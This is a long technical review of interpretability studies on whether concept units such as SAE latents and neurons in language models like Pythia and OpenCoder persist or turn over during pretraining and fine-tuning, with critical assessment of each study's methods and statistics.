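One view of pretraining is that a model acquires its concept units roughly in order from simple to complex, and then keeps most of them. Both parts are plausible, because some units need others as inputs and so can't form first, and because destroying a unit that later layers rely on tends to raise the loss. The evidence is stronger for the order than for persistence. Units that persist mostly keep firing on the same inputs, but the directions they write to the residual stream keep changing.

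### From single tokens to broader concepts

Xu and colleagues sorted the latents of their warm-started SAEs into token-level latents, which fire mostly on one token, such as "century", and concept-level latents, which fire on various tokens with a related meaning. For example, a concept-level latent for user authentication fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()". In Pythia-410M, token-level latents were present at step 0, before any training, when most other latents looked like noise. Concept-level latents formed gradually over later checkpoints, and both kinds settled towards the end.

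Even an untrained network has units for particular words. Every occurrence of a token enters the network as the same vector, so random weights give its occurrences similar activations. Token-level latents at step 0 therefore reflect the input more than anything the model has learned.

To measure how concepts form, Xu and colleagues took the 25 text positions that activated a latent most at the final checkpoint and ran them through every earlier one. They averaged the cosine similarity between all pairs of the resulting activations, then subtracted the same average for random positions:

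$$M_i(t)=\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(\text{top positions of latent } i)-\overline{\mathrm{Sim}}(\text{random positions})$$

For token-level latents, this measure was high from the start. For concept-level latents, it started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. The pattern was much the same in Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and two sizes of GPT-2, apart from a brief period early in the smaller GPT-2's training when nearly all activations pointed the same way and the measure dropped to almost zero. Because the positions come from the final checkpoint, the measure leaves out any concept that formed early and later vanished. The curves are good evidence about the order in which surviving concepts form, but they can't show how many concepts survive.

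In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) looked for the same order with crosscoders trained on 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 latents from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a theme that unites diverse contexts). More complex latents tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounted for about a tenth of the variation in when they peaked.

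The order was clearer among latents whose function is well understood. In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the preceding token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, while induction latents mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Induction latents fire when a token A appears for a second time, and help the model predict that B, the token that followed A the first time, will follow it again. Here the order follows from the mechanism, because the model can't find an earlier token that came right after an A until it can represent what came before each token.

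Bayazit and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement, as in "the keys are". On BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, Pythia-1B went from near chance to above 90% on agreement between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. It then stayed at about that level until the end, at 286 billion tokens. Their relative indirect effect divides each latent's importance among the checkpoints, and it shows that the important latents kept changing after accuracy had levelled off:

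| What the latent detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early latents detect fragments of words, while the later ones detect grammatical classes. This strongly supports the view that units form in an order, but it complicates the claim that models keep them. Among the 100 latents with the largest effects, the most important were mainly shared between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, as expected from their similar accuracy. Many others mattered at only one of the two. Some latents that seem new may be old units that began responding to more inputs. Also, people labelled the latents by reading examples,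 and the effects were measured in only one middle layer.

The same study found a multilingual version of this pattern in BLOOM-1B. After 6 billion tokens, many important latents were specific to one language, such as one for the main verb in English. Others responded across languages, including one that fired on "chief", "jefe" and "chefe", all words for a boss. Between 55 billion and 341 billion tokens, accuracy changed little, but the overlap between the ten most important latents for each language grew, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Hindi shared little with the others apart from latents for punctuation and brackets. Bayazit and colleagues suggest this is because Hindi has a more complex agreement system, in which a verb can agree with its object as well as its subject.

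Units may form in a similar order outside language models. Stecher and colleagues cite their earlier work on image classifiers, including vision transformers, in which units that fire broadly formed first, then units for categories, then units for individual classes.

### The turn around step 1,000

Ge and colleagues found that latents in the middle layers typically developed in one of two ways. Some were present in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. In the first two layers of Pythia-160M, most latents were of the first kind, which fits the explanation that early layers largely process single tokens.

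The loss falls quickly before step 1,000, even though few new latents form. Ge and colleagues propose that the model first learns how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow others. They compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, and the gap became small early in training. The loss in that period also approached the lowest value possible from these frequencies alone. They think the model only then starts to reduce its loss further by building sparse features in superposition.

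They tested this account by measuring how much space the latents occupy. If $d_i$ is a latent's decoder vector and $\hat d_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the latent's dimensionality is

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert d_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat d_i\cdot d_j)^2}$$

A latent whose direction is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. In the regular pentagon described earlier, five features share two dimensions, so each has a dimensionality of 0.4 and the total is 2. The total drops below the number of available dimensions when directions crowd together and interfere. In both Pythia models, the total fell and then rose around the turn, and in Pythia-160M it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that training compresses the initial latents to make room for new ones.

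Their evidence for persistence comes from the lengths of the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as present at a checkpoint if its vector was longer than 0.3, and most of the latents that emerged during training were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. This standard is stricter than it sounds, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints fall at step 1,000 or later, and a latent that formed at step 1,000 had to be present at no fewer than 20 of them to pass. Only 12 checkpoints fall at step 10,000 or later, so a latent that formed after step 10,000 could not pass even if it lasted until the end, and the 60% figure doesn't show whether such latents persist.

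A crosscoder could make a latent look more persistent than it is, because it assigns one firing pattern to all checkpoints. To check this, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict where a latent fires. The probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the latent's decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87. The information was therefore present in the activations when the crosscoder indicated it was.

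The directions were less stable. Around step 1,000, most latents rotated to directions nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones. They rotated more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled the ones they had just after this turn. The directions therefore persist only from the turn onward, and those in earlier checkpoints have little in common with those in the final model.

A latent can also persist while its role changes. Ge and colleagues traced the latents that Pythia-160M uses for sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", where a phrase separates the subject from its verb. Latents for plural nouns formed first, followed by latents that mark the intervening phrase or its end. Three of these phrase latents each had the largest effect on the model's choice of verb at different points in training. Throughout training, on this and two other simple tasks, removing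 a few tens of latents was enough to disrupt performance and keeping only a few tens was enough to restore it, even as the roles of latents within these groups changed.

The unembedding matrix of the Pythia models changed most at about the same time, between steps 512 and 1,600. In the dictionary that He and colleagues fitted to Pythia-1B, 24% of latents peaked early and then decayed. When they fitted another dictionary without the checkpoints before step 256, this share dropped to 0.02%. Nearly all the early losses therefore involve structure from the first few hundred steps, when the model is still close to random.

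It is unclear how general the turn is across language models. Pythia's learning rate rises until step 1,430 and falls afterwards, so the timing may partly reflect the training schedule. In OLMo-2-7B, which has a different schedule, He and colleagues found the main reorganisation between steps 9,000 and 28,000. This is 1% to 3% of the way through its main pretraining stage, roughly comparable to Pythia. But nearly all the latents in the matrix of Pythia-6.9B persisted, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. Most of the evidence for early, lasting units comes from the Pythia family, and this difference is a reason not to generalise from it.

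### A small lasting core

Stecher and colleagues make the more ambitious claim that about 50 latents form early, last through training and contribute much more to the model's computation than other latents. They call these latents "carriers" and the structure they form a "scaffold". These carriers are unrelated to the carrier sets defined earlier, so "lasting latents" is a clearer name.

They trained SAEs on four layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, at step 0 and at six later checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. A latent counts as lasting if its lineage is stable at four or more of the six later checkpoints. Pythia-160M had 51 such latents and Pythia-410M had 49. At the end of training, the two models had 2,408 and 4,114 active latents in these layers, so the lasting ones made up about 2% and 1%. The results therefore support the persistence of a small core of latents, and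 are compatible with a lot of turnover among the rest.

**Births.** According to Stecher and colleagues, the rate at which new latents appear fell about 40-fold in the first 1% of training and another tenfold over the rest. Part of this fall comes from the spacing of the checkpoints. Latents that appear and disappear between two checkpoints aren't counted, so more births are missed in long intervals than in short ones. If every latent were replaced every 1,000 steps throughout training, each interval would show the same number of births, but the measured rate per step would drop ninefold from the first interval (1,000 steps) to the second (9,000 steps).

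The 40-fold figure probably overstates how much rarer births became. The raw counts per interval are a more cautious measure. Stecher and colleagues count each birth once for every text position on which the new latent fires. By this count, births fell from the first interval to the second about eightfold in Pythia-160M, from 1.29 million to 154,000, and about fivefold in Pythia-410M, from 1.41 million to 287,000. The first interval also starts from a random network, where one would expect most latents to have no successor.

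Of the lasting latents, 37 of 51 in Pythia-160M and 29 of 49 in Pythia-410M were present by step 1,000. At that point, Pythia-160M's loss was still above 5 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), compared with about 2.9 at the end of training. About a third of the lasting latents were already weakly active in the untrained network.

Stecher and colleagues argue that a stricter definition of a lasting latent strengthens the case for early formation. If a latent must be stable at five checkpoints to count as lasting, 86% of lasting latents date from step 1,000, and if it must be stable at all six, 100% do. The 100% figure is true by definition, because step 1,000 is one of the six checkpoints. The original criterion also favours latents that form early, since one that forms after step 40,000 has too few checkpoints left to meet it.

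Latents that fired on a wide variety of text were far more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter at step 1,000 lasted to the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. In Pythia-410M the figures were 38% and 0.4%. Stecher and colleagues suggest that broad latents receive a training signal from more positions and are less likely to stop firing. But these survival rates are hard to reconcile with the number of lasting latents. Pythia-160M had 3,198 active latents at step 1,000, so 43% of the broadest quarter would be about 340, nearly ten times the 37 they count as lasting from that step. Their appendix mentions further criteria, including a high position in the hierarchy of firing patterns, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the core of 50 was selected from a larger group of survivors.

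### How much the lasting latents matter

To test whether the lasting latents matter, Stecher and colleagues removed them from all four layers at once and measured the increase in loss. They then did the same with two other groups of about the same size. One group contained latents that had not lasted, taken from the same layers and the same level of the hierarchy. The other contained "leaves", the latents at the bottom of the hierarchy, whose firing patterns contain no other latent's. The increases below are in nats, with 95% intervals in brackets. They are measured from the loss with the SAEs' reconstructions in place, so they don't include the SAEs' own errors.

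| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Same level, not lasting | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

An increase of 0.90 nats is large, since it means the typical probability the model assigns to the correct next token falls to about 40% of its former value. Removing latents one at a time had shown no clear difference between levels of the hierarchy, so the effect appears only when the group is removed together.

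In Pythia-160M, the comparison that isolates persistence is inconclusive. Removing lasting latents raises the loss by 0.33 nats more than removing the matched group, but the intervals overlap widely. Treating the two estimates as independent gives an interval of about −0.16 to 0.82 nats for the difference. A paired comparison on the same text could be more precise, but Stecher and colleagues don't report one. They report that removing lasting latents raises the loss about 91 times as much as removing leaves, but this ratio means little because the effect of removing leaves is indistinguishable from zero.

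The result for Pythia-410M is clearer. The intervals are far apart, and the gap between lasting and matched latents reappeared when Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other random initialisations. However, removing leaves does more damage than removing the matched latents in this model, the opposite of the result in Pythia-160M. Firing frequency could also explain the gap between lasting and matched latents, because the two groups are matched on layer and hierarchy level but not on how often they fire. Lasting latents tend to fire broadly, and removing a latent that fires more often will usually do more damage, regardless of its age.

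A more serious problem for this view is that nearly all the measured effect of the lasting latents comes from ones that barely qualify as concept units. Stecher and colleagues had a language model label all 51 lasting latents in Pythia-160M and divided them by its confidence in the labels. Removing the 32 with reasonably clear labels, such as discourse markers and word endings, raised the loss by 0.001 nats. Removing the other 19 raised it by 0.91 nats, with a wide interval from 0.06 to 2.55. Many of these 19 fire on symbols for unreadable characters, fragments of Chinese or Japanese characters, or boundaries in HTML. Stecher and colleagues maintain that the scaffold result holds without these 19, but that can be true only of its structure, because the remaining latents have no measurable effect on the loss.

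To test whether the lasting latents' early decoder directions would still work in the final model, Stecher and colleagues then replaced each one's final decoder vector with its vector from step 1,000 and changed nothing else. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in Pythia-160M and 0.61 in Pythia-410M, slightly more than when they removed the latents. Replacing the encoder vectors instead raised it by 0.58 and 0.44 nats. The early decoder directions were therefore useless or slightly harmful to the final model. Stecher and colleagues conclude that early training fixes when a latent fires, and that later training determines the direction it writes.

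This fits the large turn in directions that Ge and colleagues found, but the contrast between firing and direction results partly from the method. Latents were matched by their firing patterns, so any latent whose pattern changed too much would have dropped out of the lasting group, whereas a change in direction would not have excluded it. An old direction may also fail because the later layers have changed.

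If the core forms early, it should be identifiable early. Stecher and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict which latents would last, using six properties of each latent at step 1,000, mainly how varied its firing was and how many other latents' firing patterns it contained. The AUC was 0.80 for Pythia-160M and 0.83 for Pythia-410M. An AUC of 0.80 means that the predictor ranks a latent that will last above one that won't 80% of the time. On layers left out of the training data, the AUC was 0.74 to 0.79.

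The predictor does much better than chance, but not well enough to pick out the core. Only 37 of the 3,198 latents in Pythia-160M turned out to last. Four of the predictor's top 37 choices were correct, and finding about half of the 37 would require checking its top 370.

**Growth of the hierarchy.** Stecher and colleagues also claim that the lasting latents organise those that form later. They link a broad latent to a narrower one in another layer if they fire on a large enough share of the same positions. In Pythia-160M, the share of active latents reachable from the lasting ones through these links rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. But about half of this increase came between steps 80,000 and 120,000, when the number of linked latents barely changed, from 1,396 to 1,415. The share rose in that period because the total number of active latents fell from 3,115 to 2,295, mostly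 because of the collapse in layer 11 described earlier. Pythia-410M had no such collapse, and its share still rose from 23% to 53%, so some growth is likely. The links reflect shared context more than shared meaning. For example, a latent for sentence openers such as "However" is linked to a narrower one for hashtags and function words.

Stecher and colleagues found no lasting latents in layer 11 of Pythia-160M. They attribute this to the collapse, after which replacing the layer's activations with their average did less harm than replacing them with the SAE's reconstruction. But four of the six checkpoints came before the collapse, enough for a latent to meet the stated criterion. Either a latent also had to be alive at the end of training to count as lasting, or layer 11 had no stable core even while its SAE was working.

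The SAEs had very little training. Stecher and colleagues trained each one on at most 256,000 token positions, while Ge and colleagues trained their crosscoders on 800 million tokens. Undertrained SAEs may miss many narrow latents or fail to find them twice, which would exaggerate the advantage of broad latents, including in the prediction test.

### Neurons that recur across models

Comparing neurons provides a test that doesn't rely on learned dictionaries. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, compared five GPT-2 Small models trained separately from different starting weights. They looked for universal neurons, which respond to the same text as some neuron in another model. For each neuron, they found its highest correlation with any neuron in another model across 5 million tokens. They then subtracted its highest correlation after randomly mixing the other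 model's neurons, and counted the neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

About 4.7% of neurons were universal at step 100,000, a quarter of the way through training, and 5.7% were universal at step 300,000. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers, while neurons in layers 2 to 5 were less stable. Only about 6% would have remained universal if status at one checkpoint were unrelated to status at the next, so this is strong persistence for individual neurons.

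Removing the universal neurons also changed the models' predictions substantially, most of all in the first layer. Nandan and colleagues report that removing all the non-universal neurons had a minimal effect. Taken literally, this would mean the models hardly need about 95% of their MLP neurons, which is hard to believe. The comparison would be more convincing if it used a random group of non-universal neurons, equal in number to the universal ones.

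The study provides little evidence about early formation, because its first checkpoint comes long after the period in which Pythia's latents formed. It also measures whether a neuron stays universal, not whether it keeps responding to the same thing. A neuron could match one partner in another model at step 100,000 and a different one at step 200,000 and still count as persistent. Even with 80% persistence, up to a third of the universal group at step 200,000 could have been new, because the group grew from 4.7% to 5.6% of neurons between the first two checkpoints. The group is also small and unusual, chosen because its members recur across models. Its stability need not extend to the neurons that carry a particular concept, and in Wilam's study of a code model, the sets of neurons that did so never stabilised.

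## The view that units are replaced while behaviour stays the same

Representational drift is a change in which neurons carry a piece of information while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam cites studies, including work on the parietal and olfactory cortex, that describe such changes over days and weeks. The information can still be read from the population as a whole. The second view of pretraining is that language models drift in a similar way, learning a concept early and continuing to handle it equally well while the neurons they use for it keep changing. The most detailed evidence is Wilam's study of the code model OpenCoder-1.5B, which compares every change with a noise floor.

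### How Wilam identified the carriers

Wilam used 35 checkpoints of OpenCoder, taken between 4.19 billion and 2.03 trillion training tokens, all at a constant learning rate. The checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for the first 84 billion tokens. After that, the gaps grow from 5,000 to 91,000 steps.

The concepts are 169 constructs of Python, such as the for loop and the function "len". For each one, Wilam generated a set of prompts, A, in which the construct plays its grammatical role, and a set B, in which the same token appears in a string, a comment or a name. A third set, C, contains ordinary code and serves for all constructs. A neuron's activation $x$ is first converted into units of its usual variation, and its score for the construct is the difference between its averages on A and B:

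$$z=\frac{x-\mu_0}{\sigma_0},\qquad p=\bar z_A-\bar z_B$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the neuron's mean and spread on set C at the same kind of position. Subtracting the average on B removes the response to the token itself. The conversion matters because neurons differ in scale. If a neuron's average rises from 10 on B to 11 on A and its usual spread is 5, it scores 0.2. If another neuron's average rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and its usual spread is 0.1, it scores 4.

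Wilam calls the full list of scores a calibrated concept profile. The top 5% of scores define the carrier set, whose noise floor is 0.16. The method can only follow constructs that someone has already named. In a companion paper on the method, Wilam also acknowledges that two choices remain untested: which collection of code sets how often each kind of surrounding appears in the prompts, and which token the activations are read at.

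### Three timescales

Wilam expected most carrier sets to settle during training, and wrote this down with nine predictions before analysing the checkpoints. None of the 169 sets settled. The model's loss, its reliance on the carriers and the membership of the carrier sets each changed differently over training.

The loss settled first. For 16 of the 169 constructs, Wilam measured the loss at positions where Python's grammar determines or narrows down the next token, such as the colon after "for x in y". In the first 4% of training, up to 84 billion tokens, the loss fell in 15 of the 24 series measured, stayed flat in 6 and rose in 3. Over the remaining 96%, it stayed flat in 20, rose in 4 and fell in none.

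This is a narrow sense of "behaviour". Later uses of a name that a construct introduces, such as the x in a loop's body, are harder to predict. The loss on them fell from 6.0 to 2.5 nats, still well above the lowest possible value. OpenCoder's developers also trained a side branch with a falling learning rate. On that branch, the loss at the grammatical positions ended below its earlier floor by more than the noise in 7 of 23 series. The training data changed at the same time as the learning rate, so either change could be the reason.

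To measure reliance, Wilam removed each construct's current carriers and compared the rise in loss with the rise from removing random sets of the same size. The first row below gives the median difference for the 16 constructs, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | 4.19 billion tokens | 84 billion | 2.03 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra loss, in nats | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.14) | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.66) | 0.40 (0.10 to 0.70) |
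| Constructs above the average random set | 12 | 14 | 14 |
| Constructs above all 320 random sets | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The model clearly relies on the carriers. Wilam's further claim, that this reliance grew until the end of training, is less certain, because most of the evidence for growth comes from the first 4% of training. After that, the intervals overlap almost entirely, and the number of constructs that exceed all the random sets stays at 8. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that reliance did not fall, even though the raw size of the carriers' response shrank over training for 148 of the 169 constructs.

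Membership of the carrier sets kept changing throughout training. Wilam compared checkpoints at fixed distances, because more neurons leave a set over a long gap than over a short one. Over gaps of 20,000 to 30,000 steps, turnover above the noise floor fell from 0.40 just after 84 billion tokens to 0.30 at the end of training. Including the noise floor of 0.16, roughly 46% of a carrier set, or about 3,400 neurons, still changed over such a gap late in training.

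The 5% cut does not cause this. Wilam tried six cuts, which gave sets of 744 to 14,424 neurons, and no construct settled under any of them. The whole profile, with no cut applied, also kept changing, at a rate that slowed similarly.

To check whether the test could detect settling, Wilam added artificial settlings to the measured curves and reran it. The test detected at least 99% of abrupt settlings at every point tried, from 84 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. It also detected at least 99% of gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens, but none at 1 or 1.5 trillion. It would therefore have missed a slow approach to stability over the last three quarters of training, and the steady decline in turnover is what such an approach would look like. The study shows that the carriers had not settled by the end of the run, but it does not rule out that they would settle later.

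### What happened to the old carriers

If the model had only added new carriers alongside the old ones, the old ones should still carry the function. To test this, Wilam removed from the final model the sets measured at 84 billion tokens. By then only 14% of their members were still carriers, compared with 5% for two random sets. Removing them raised the loss by 0.14 nats more than removing random sets, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42, and by 0.28 nats less than removing the current carriers. Wilam concludes that the old sets no longer carry the function.

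That fairly describes the typical construct, but not all of them. For 4 of the 14 constructs with an old set to test, removing the old set did more damage than removing any of the 320 random sets. By chance, this would happen for about 0.04 of the 14 constructs. The extra damage may come from the 14% of members that were still carriers. Wilam could check this by removing only the neurons that were no longer carriers.

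Wilam counted 18 million departures of neurons from construct sets between neighbouring checkpoints, and 57% of the departed neurons later rejoined the same set, after a median absence of 10,000 steps. By comparison, 17% of other neurons outside the set at the same moment later entered it. No earlier set reassembled as a whole. For 167 of the 169 constructs, every checkpoint's set was most similar to that of an adjacent checkpoint. Wilam suggests that a lasting pool of neurons can carry each construct, and that the model uses a changing sample of them.

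The gap between 57% and 17% probably overstates how much the departed neurons differ from others outside the set. About a third of them had dropped only to between the top 5% and the top 10%, so they had much less far to climb back than a typical neuron outside the set. Wilam shows that 92.5% of departures were drops larger than measurement noise, which rules out jitter at the boundary, but a control group matched on rank is still needed to make the two groups comparable.

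### Four measurement errors

Wilam reports four errors in the first analysis, two of which had made constructs seem to settle:

- The last checkpoints had only close neighbours to compare with, because training ended soon afterwards. Less changes over a short gap, so 12 constructs seemed to settle at 1.527 trillion tokens.
- On the side branch, which is short, nearly every value passed the threshold for settling from the start. All 169 constructs seemed to settle at its first checkpoint.
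- The code measured the size of the response in standardised units, in which it grew for 144 constructs. In raw units it shrank for 148.
- Dividing the turnover over a long gap by the number of steps made the rate of change look constant. Turnover does not grow in proportion to time, and at fixed gaps the rate keeps falling.

Wilam fixed the hypothesis and predictions in advance but corrected the rule for detecting a settling after seeing the data, which weakens the evidence. The test with artificial settlings partly makes up for this, since it shows that the corrected rule can find a settling where there is one.

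The evidence in Wilam is also limited to one training run of one model, with synthetic prompts in one of the 607 programming languages the model was trained on. The first checkpoint comes after 4.19 billion tokens, when nearly all the constructs already had concentrated profiles, so the checkpoints do not show how carriers form.

### Why the carriers might keep changing

Wilam considers five explanations for why a construct's carriers keep changing after the loss at its grammatical positions has stopped falling.

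The simplest explanation is diffusion. Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived that, in a two-layer network, the noise in training keeps pushing the weights along directions that don't affect the loss. But the carriers' drift slowed down during training, and how often the model meets a construct made no difference to it. Diffusion alone would produce a steady drift under a constant learning rate, and a slower one for frequent constructs. The we. measurements don't fit pure diffusion either. If each step moved a weight by the learning rate $\eta$ in an independent direction, $D$ steps would move it by about $\eta\sqrt{D}$, or 0.0095 for 1,000 steps at OpenCoder's rate of 0.0003. In the one layer that Wilam measured, the weights moved 0.65 of that expected distance over 20,000 to 30,000 steps early in training, and only 0.30 late in training. Successive steps increasingly cancelled out, as if the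 weights were confined to a shrinking region.

There is only weak evidence that new learning pushes carriers out by recruiting their neurons for other constructs. Constructs turned over slightly more when the other sets grew, but the correlation was only 0.09, and the neurons that belonged to many sets turned over least. A neuron might also come to respond more to related constructs and less to its own. An early analysis seemed to support this, but the effect came from tokens that appeared in only one of the two sets of prompts. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training, could change the carriers even without a learning signal. Wilam does not regard it as a main cause because the weights in that layer grew by more than 80%, although OpenCoder's decay setting is unpublished.

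Wilam favours the fifth explanation, that many different sets of neurons can do the same job and training moves the model among them. This fits the flat loss, the weak effect of the old sets and the returning neurons. It also fits the results from linear probes, which could still identify a construct from the activations more than 99% of the time at each of three checkpoints. But Wilam proposed this explanation after seeing these results, and it partly restates them. Wilam also acknowledges that it doesn't explain why the region in which the weights wander should shrink.

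### Facts and grammar in other models

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, found even greater turnover for facts. They tested OLMo-7B, a general language model, on 906 individual facts that cover 12 kinds of relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. They scored each MLP neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the correct answer:

$$I(v)=\log p(w\mid x+\text{output}_v)-\log p(w\mid x)$$

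Here $x$ is the residual stream and $w$ is the correct token. They then compared the top 1% of neurons at consecutive checkpoints by Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap peaked at 10.2% around step 70,000 and fell to 4.9% by step 600,000. If the sets are the same size, about 81% of the neurons changed between checkpoints at the peak and about 91% at step 600,000.

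Wang and colleagues report no noise floor, so part of this turnover may come from the measurement. Their later checkpoints were also further apart, which by itself lowers the overlap. They do not show that the model's accuracy on these facts stayed level while the neurons changed, so the result supports the claim that neurons are replaced, but not that behaviour stays the same when they are.

The same study contains a strong counterexample, which shows that heavy turnover is not a general property of language models. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has 64 separate MLP blocks and sends each token through only eight. Its overlap rose to 44.2%, which means about 61% of the top neurons persisted from one checkpoint to the next. The two models differ in training data, depth and design, so it is unclear what made OLMoE more stable.

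The evidence from grammar is mixed. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and ten separately trained copies of Pythia-410M. Their sentences had a distracting noun before the verb, such as "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet". The models learned the task by step 2,000 of 143,000. Pythia-1B got 99% of sentence pairs right at that step, and accuracy then fell slightly, to 95%.

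They looked for the components responsible, including attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step that each carry information between positions in their own way. The agreement gap $G$ is the log probability of the correct verb minus that of the wrong one. A component's necessity is the share of the gap that disappears when one replaces its activations with their average:

$$\text{Nec}=\frac{G-G_{\text{averaged}}}{G}$$

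In the final Pythia-1B, removing the most important head reduces the gap from 3.48 to 1.15, a necessity of 67%. They also measured sufficiency, which is how far the prediction moves towards the other verb when the component receives its activations from a matching sentence whose subject is plural instead of singular, or the reverse.

The heads changed after accuracy had levelled off. In Pythia-1B, a head in layer 15 was the most important at step 2,000, with a score of 49% (the lower of its necessity and sufficiency). By the end of training, its score had fallen to 4% and a head in layer 13 was the most important. The top three heads changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all eleven runs, although the most important head stayed the same in four of the ten Pythia-410M runs.

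The neurons mostly persisted. Yao and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated contribution to agreement and found the smallest top group that was at least 50% necessary and sufficient. In Pythia-1B, this group shrank from 555 neurons at step 2,000 to 31 at the end, and 29 of those 31 had already belonged to the group of 41 at step 50,000. Many of the important neurons stayed in the group but affected the output by a different route, feeding the layer 15 head early on and the layer 13 head later.

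Two of the smaller models showed a different pattern after sudden jumps in their training loss. In one of them, none of the 12 neurons in the group at step 50,000 belonged to the final group of 30, yet the model's accuracy on agreement did not fall. This is a clear case of units being replaced while behaviour stayed the same, but a disturbance in training seems to have triggered it.

### Turnover after fine-tuning or damage

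Two comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, seem to contradict each other. One comes from *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra, 2026), a paper mainly about how assistants refuse requests. For each model and task, the researchers picked the 200 neurons that best distinguished two groups of prompts. Across three tasks and two pairs of models, 8% to 29% of the tuned model's top 200 were also in the original model's top 200. For the two tasks unrelated to refusal, capital cities and subject–verb agreement, the range was 12% to 29%.

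Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual neurons. But they report no noise floor, and outside their main refusal benchmark they used only eight prompts on each side. With so few prompts, a second measurement of the same model might also produce a different top 200. If it recovered only 40% of the neurons, an overlap of 29% after fine-tuning would mean that most of them had persisted. Chance alone would give less than one shared neuron, so some neurons certainly persisted, but we don't know how many were replaced.

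Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found much more stability in Llama 3.1 8B. He multiplied each neuron's input weights by the model's unembedding matrix to find the vocabulary token they matched best. For 75.4% of the 458,752 neurons, the best match was the same before and after instruction tuning. One neuron matched "dog" in both models, and when Davies held its output at a high value, the tuned model always named dogs as its favourite animal.

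Both results can be true, because a neuron can keep its best-matching token and still drop out of a top 200 if others now respond more strongly. The figure from Davies also comes from the weights alone, without running any prompts. It shows that fine-tuning left most neurons matched to roughly the same thing, but it doesn't show whether the model used them for the same tasks.

In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) forced the replacement by deleting neurons. They took small language models trained to label names in text and removed the half of the neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. DistilBERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, fell from 0.937 to 0.034, then recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data. Other neurons had taken over the concept, with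 the largest share now in layer 4 instead of layer 6. One neuron that had responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Palestinian" as well.

This supports the idea of a pool of neurons able to carry a concept, but in DistilGPT2, at least, the deleted neurons were not the ones the task depended on most. Deleting the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number at random lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219. Lo and colleagues also caution that the link between what a neuron responded to before and what it relearned is unclear. Recovery from damage shows that other neurons can come to represent a concept, but it doesn't show that ordinary training keeps moving concepts to new neurons.

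### Whether this contradicts persistence

Much of the conflict with the evidence for lasting units arises because the studies tracked different kinds of unit. A latent in the residual stream can persist while the neurons that produce it change. Suppose ten neurons each add 0.1 to the same direction, and training replaces them with ten others that each add 0.1. Turnover among the neurons is 100%, but the direction is as strong as before, and a crosscoder or a probe would detect no change. Wilam reconciles the findings in a similar way, arguing that the model consolidates the ability to read out the concept rather than the particular neurons.

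The size of a group and how it was selected also matter. The agreement group in Pythia-1B contains 31 neurons, about 0.02% of the model's total, chosen for their effect on the output, while Wilam's smallest sets contain 744 neurons chosen for their response. A large changing set could contain a small stable core that averages over thousands of neurons would hide. The same applies to the universal neurons and the lasting latents, which are also small, selected groups.

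The studies' results may differ for reasons beyond what each one followed. Most of the evidence for persistence comes from Pythia, whose learning rate falls for nearly all of training, while OpenCoder's stayed constant. Smaller steps should change the neurons less, so Pythia's units may persist partly because of its training schedule. On OpenCoder's side branch, where the learning rate did fall, carriers changed more slowly for all 169 constructs, but the data changed too, so the cause is uncertain.

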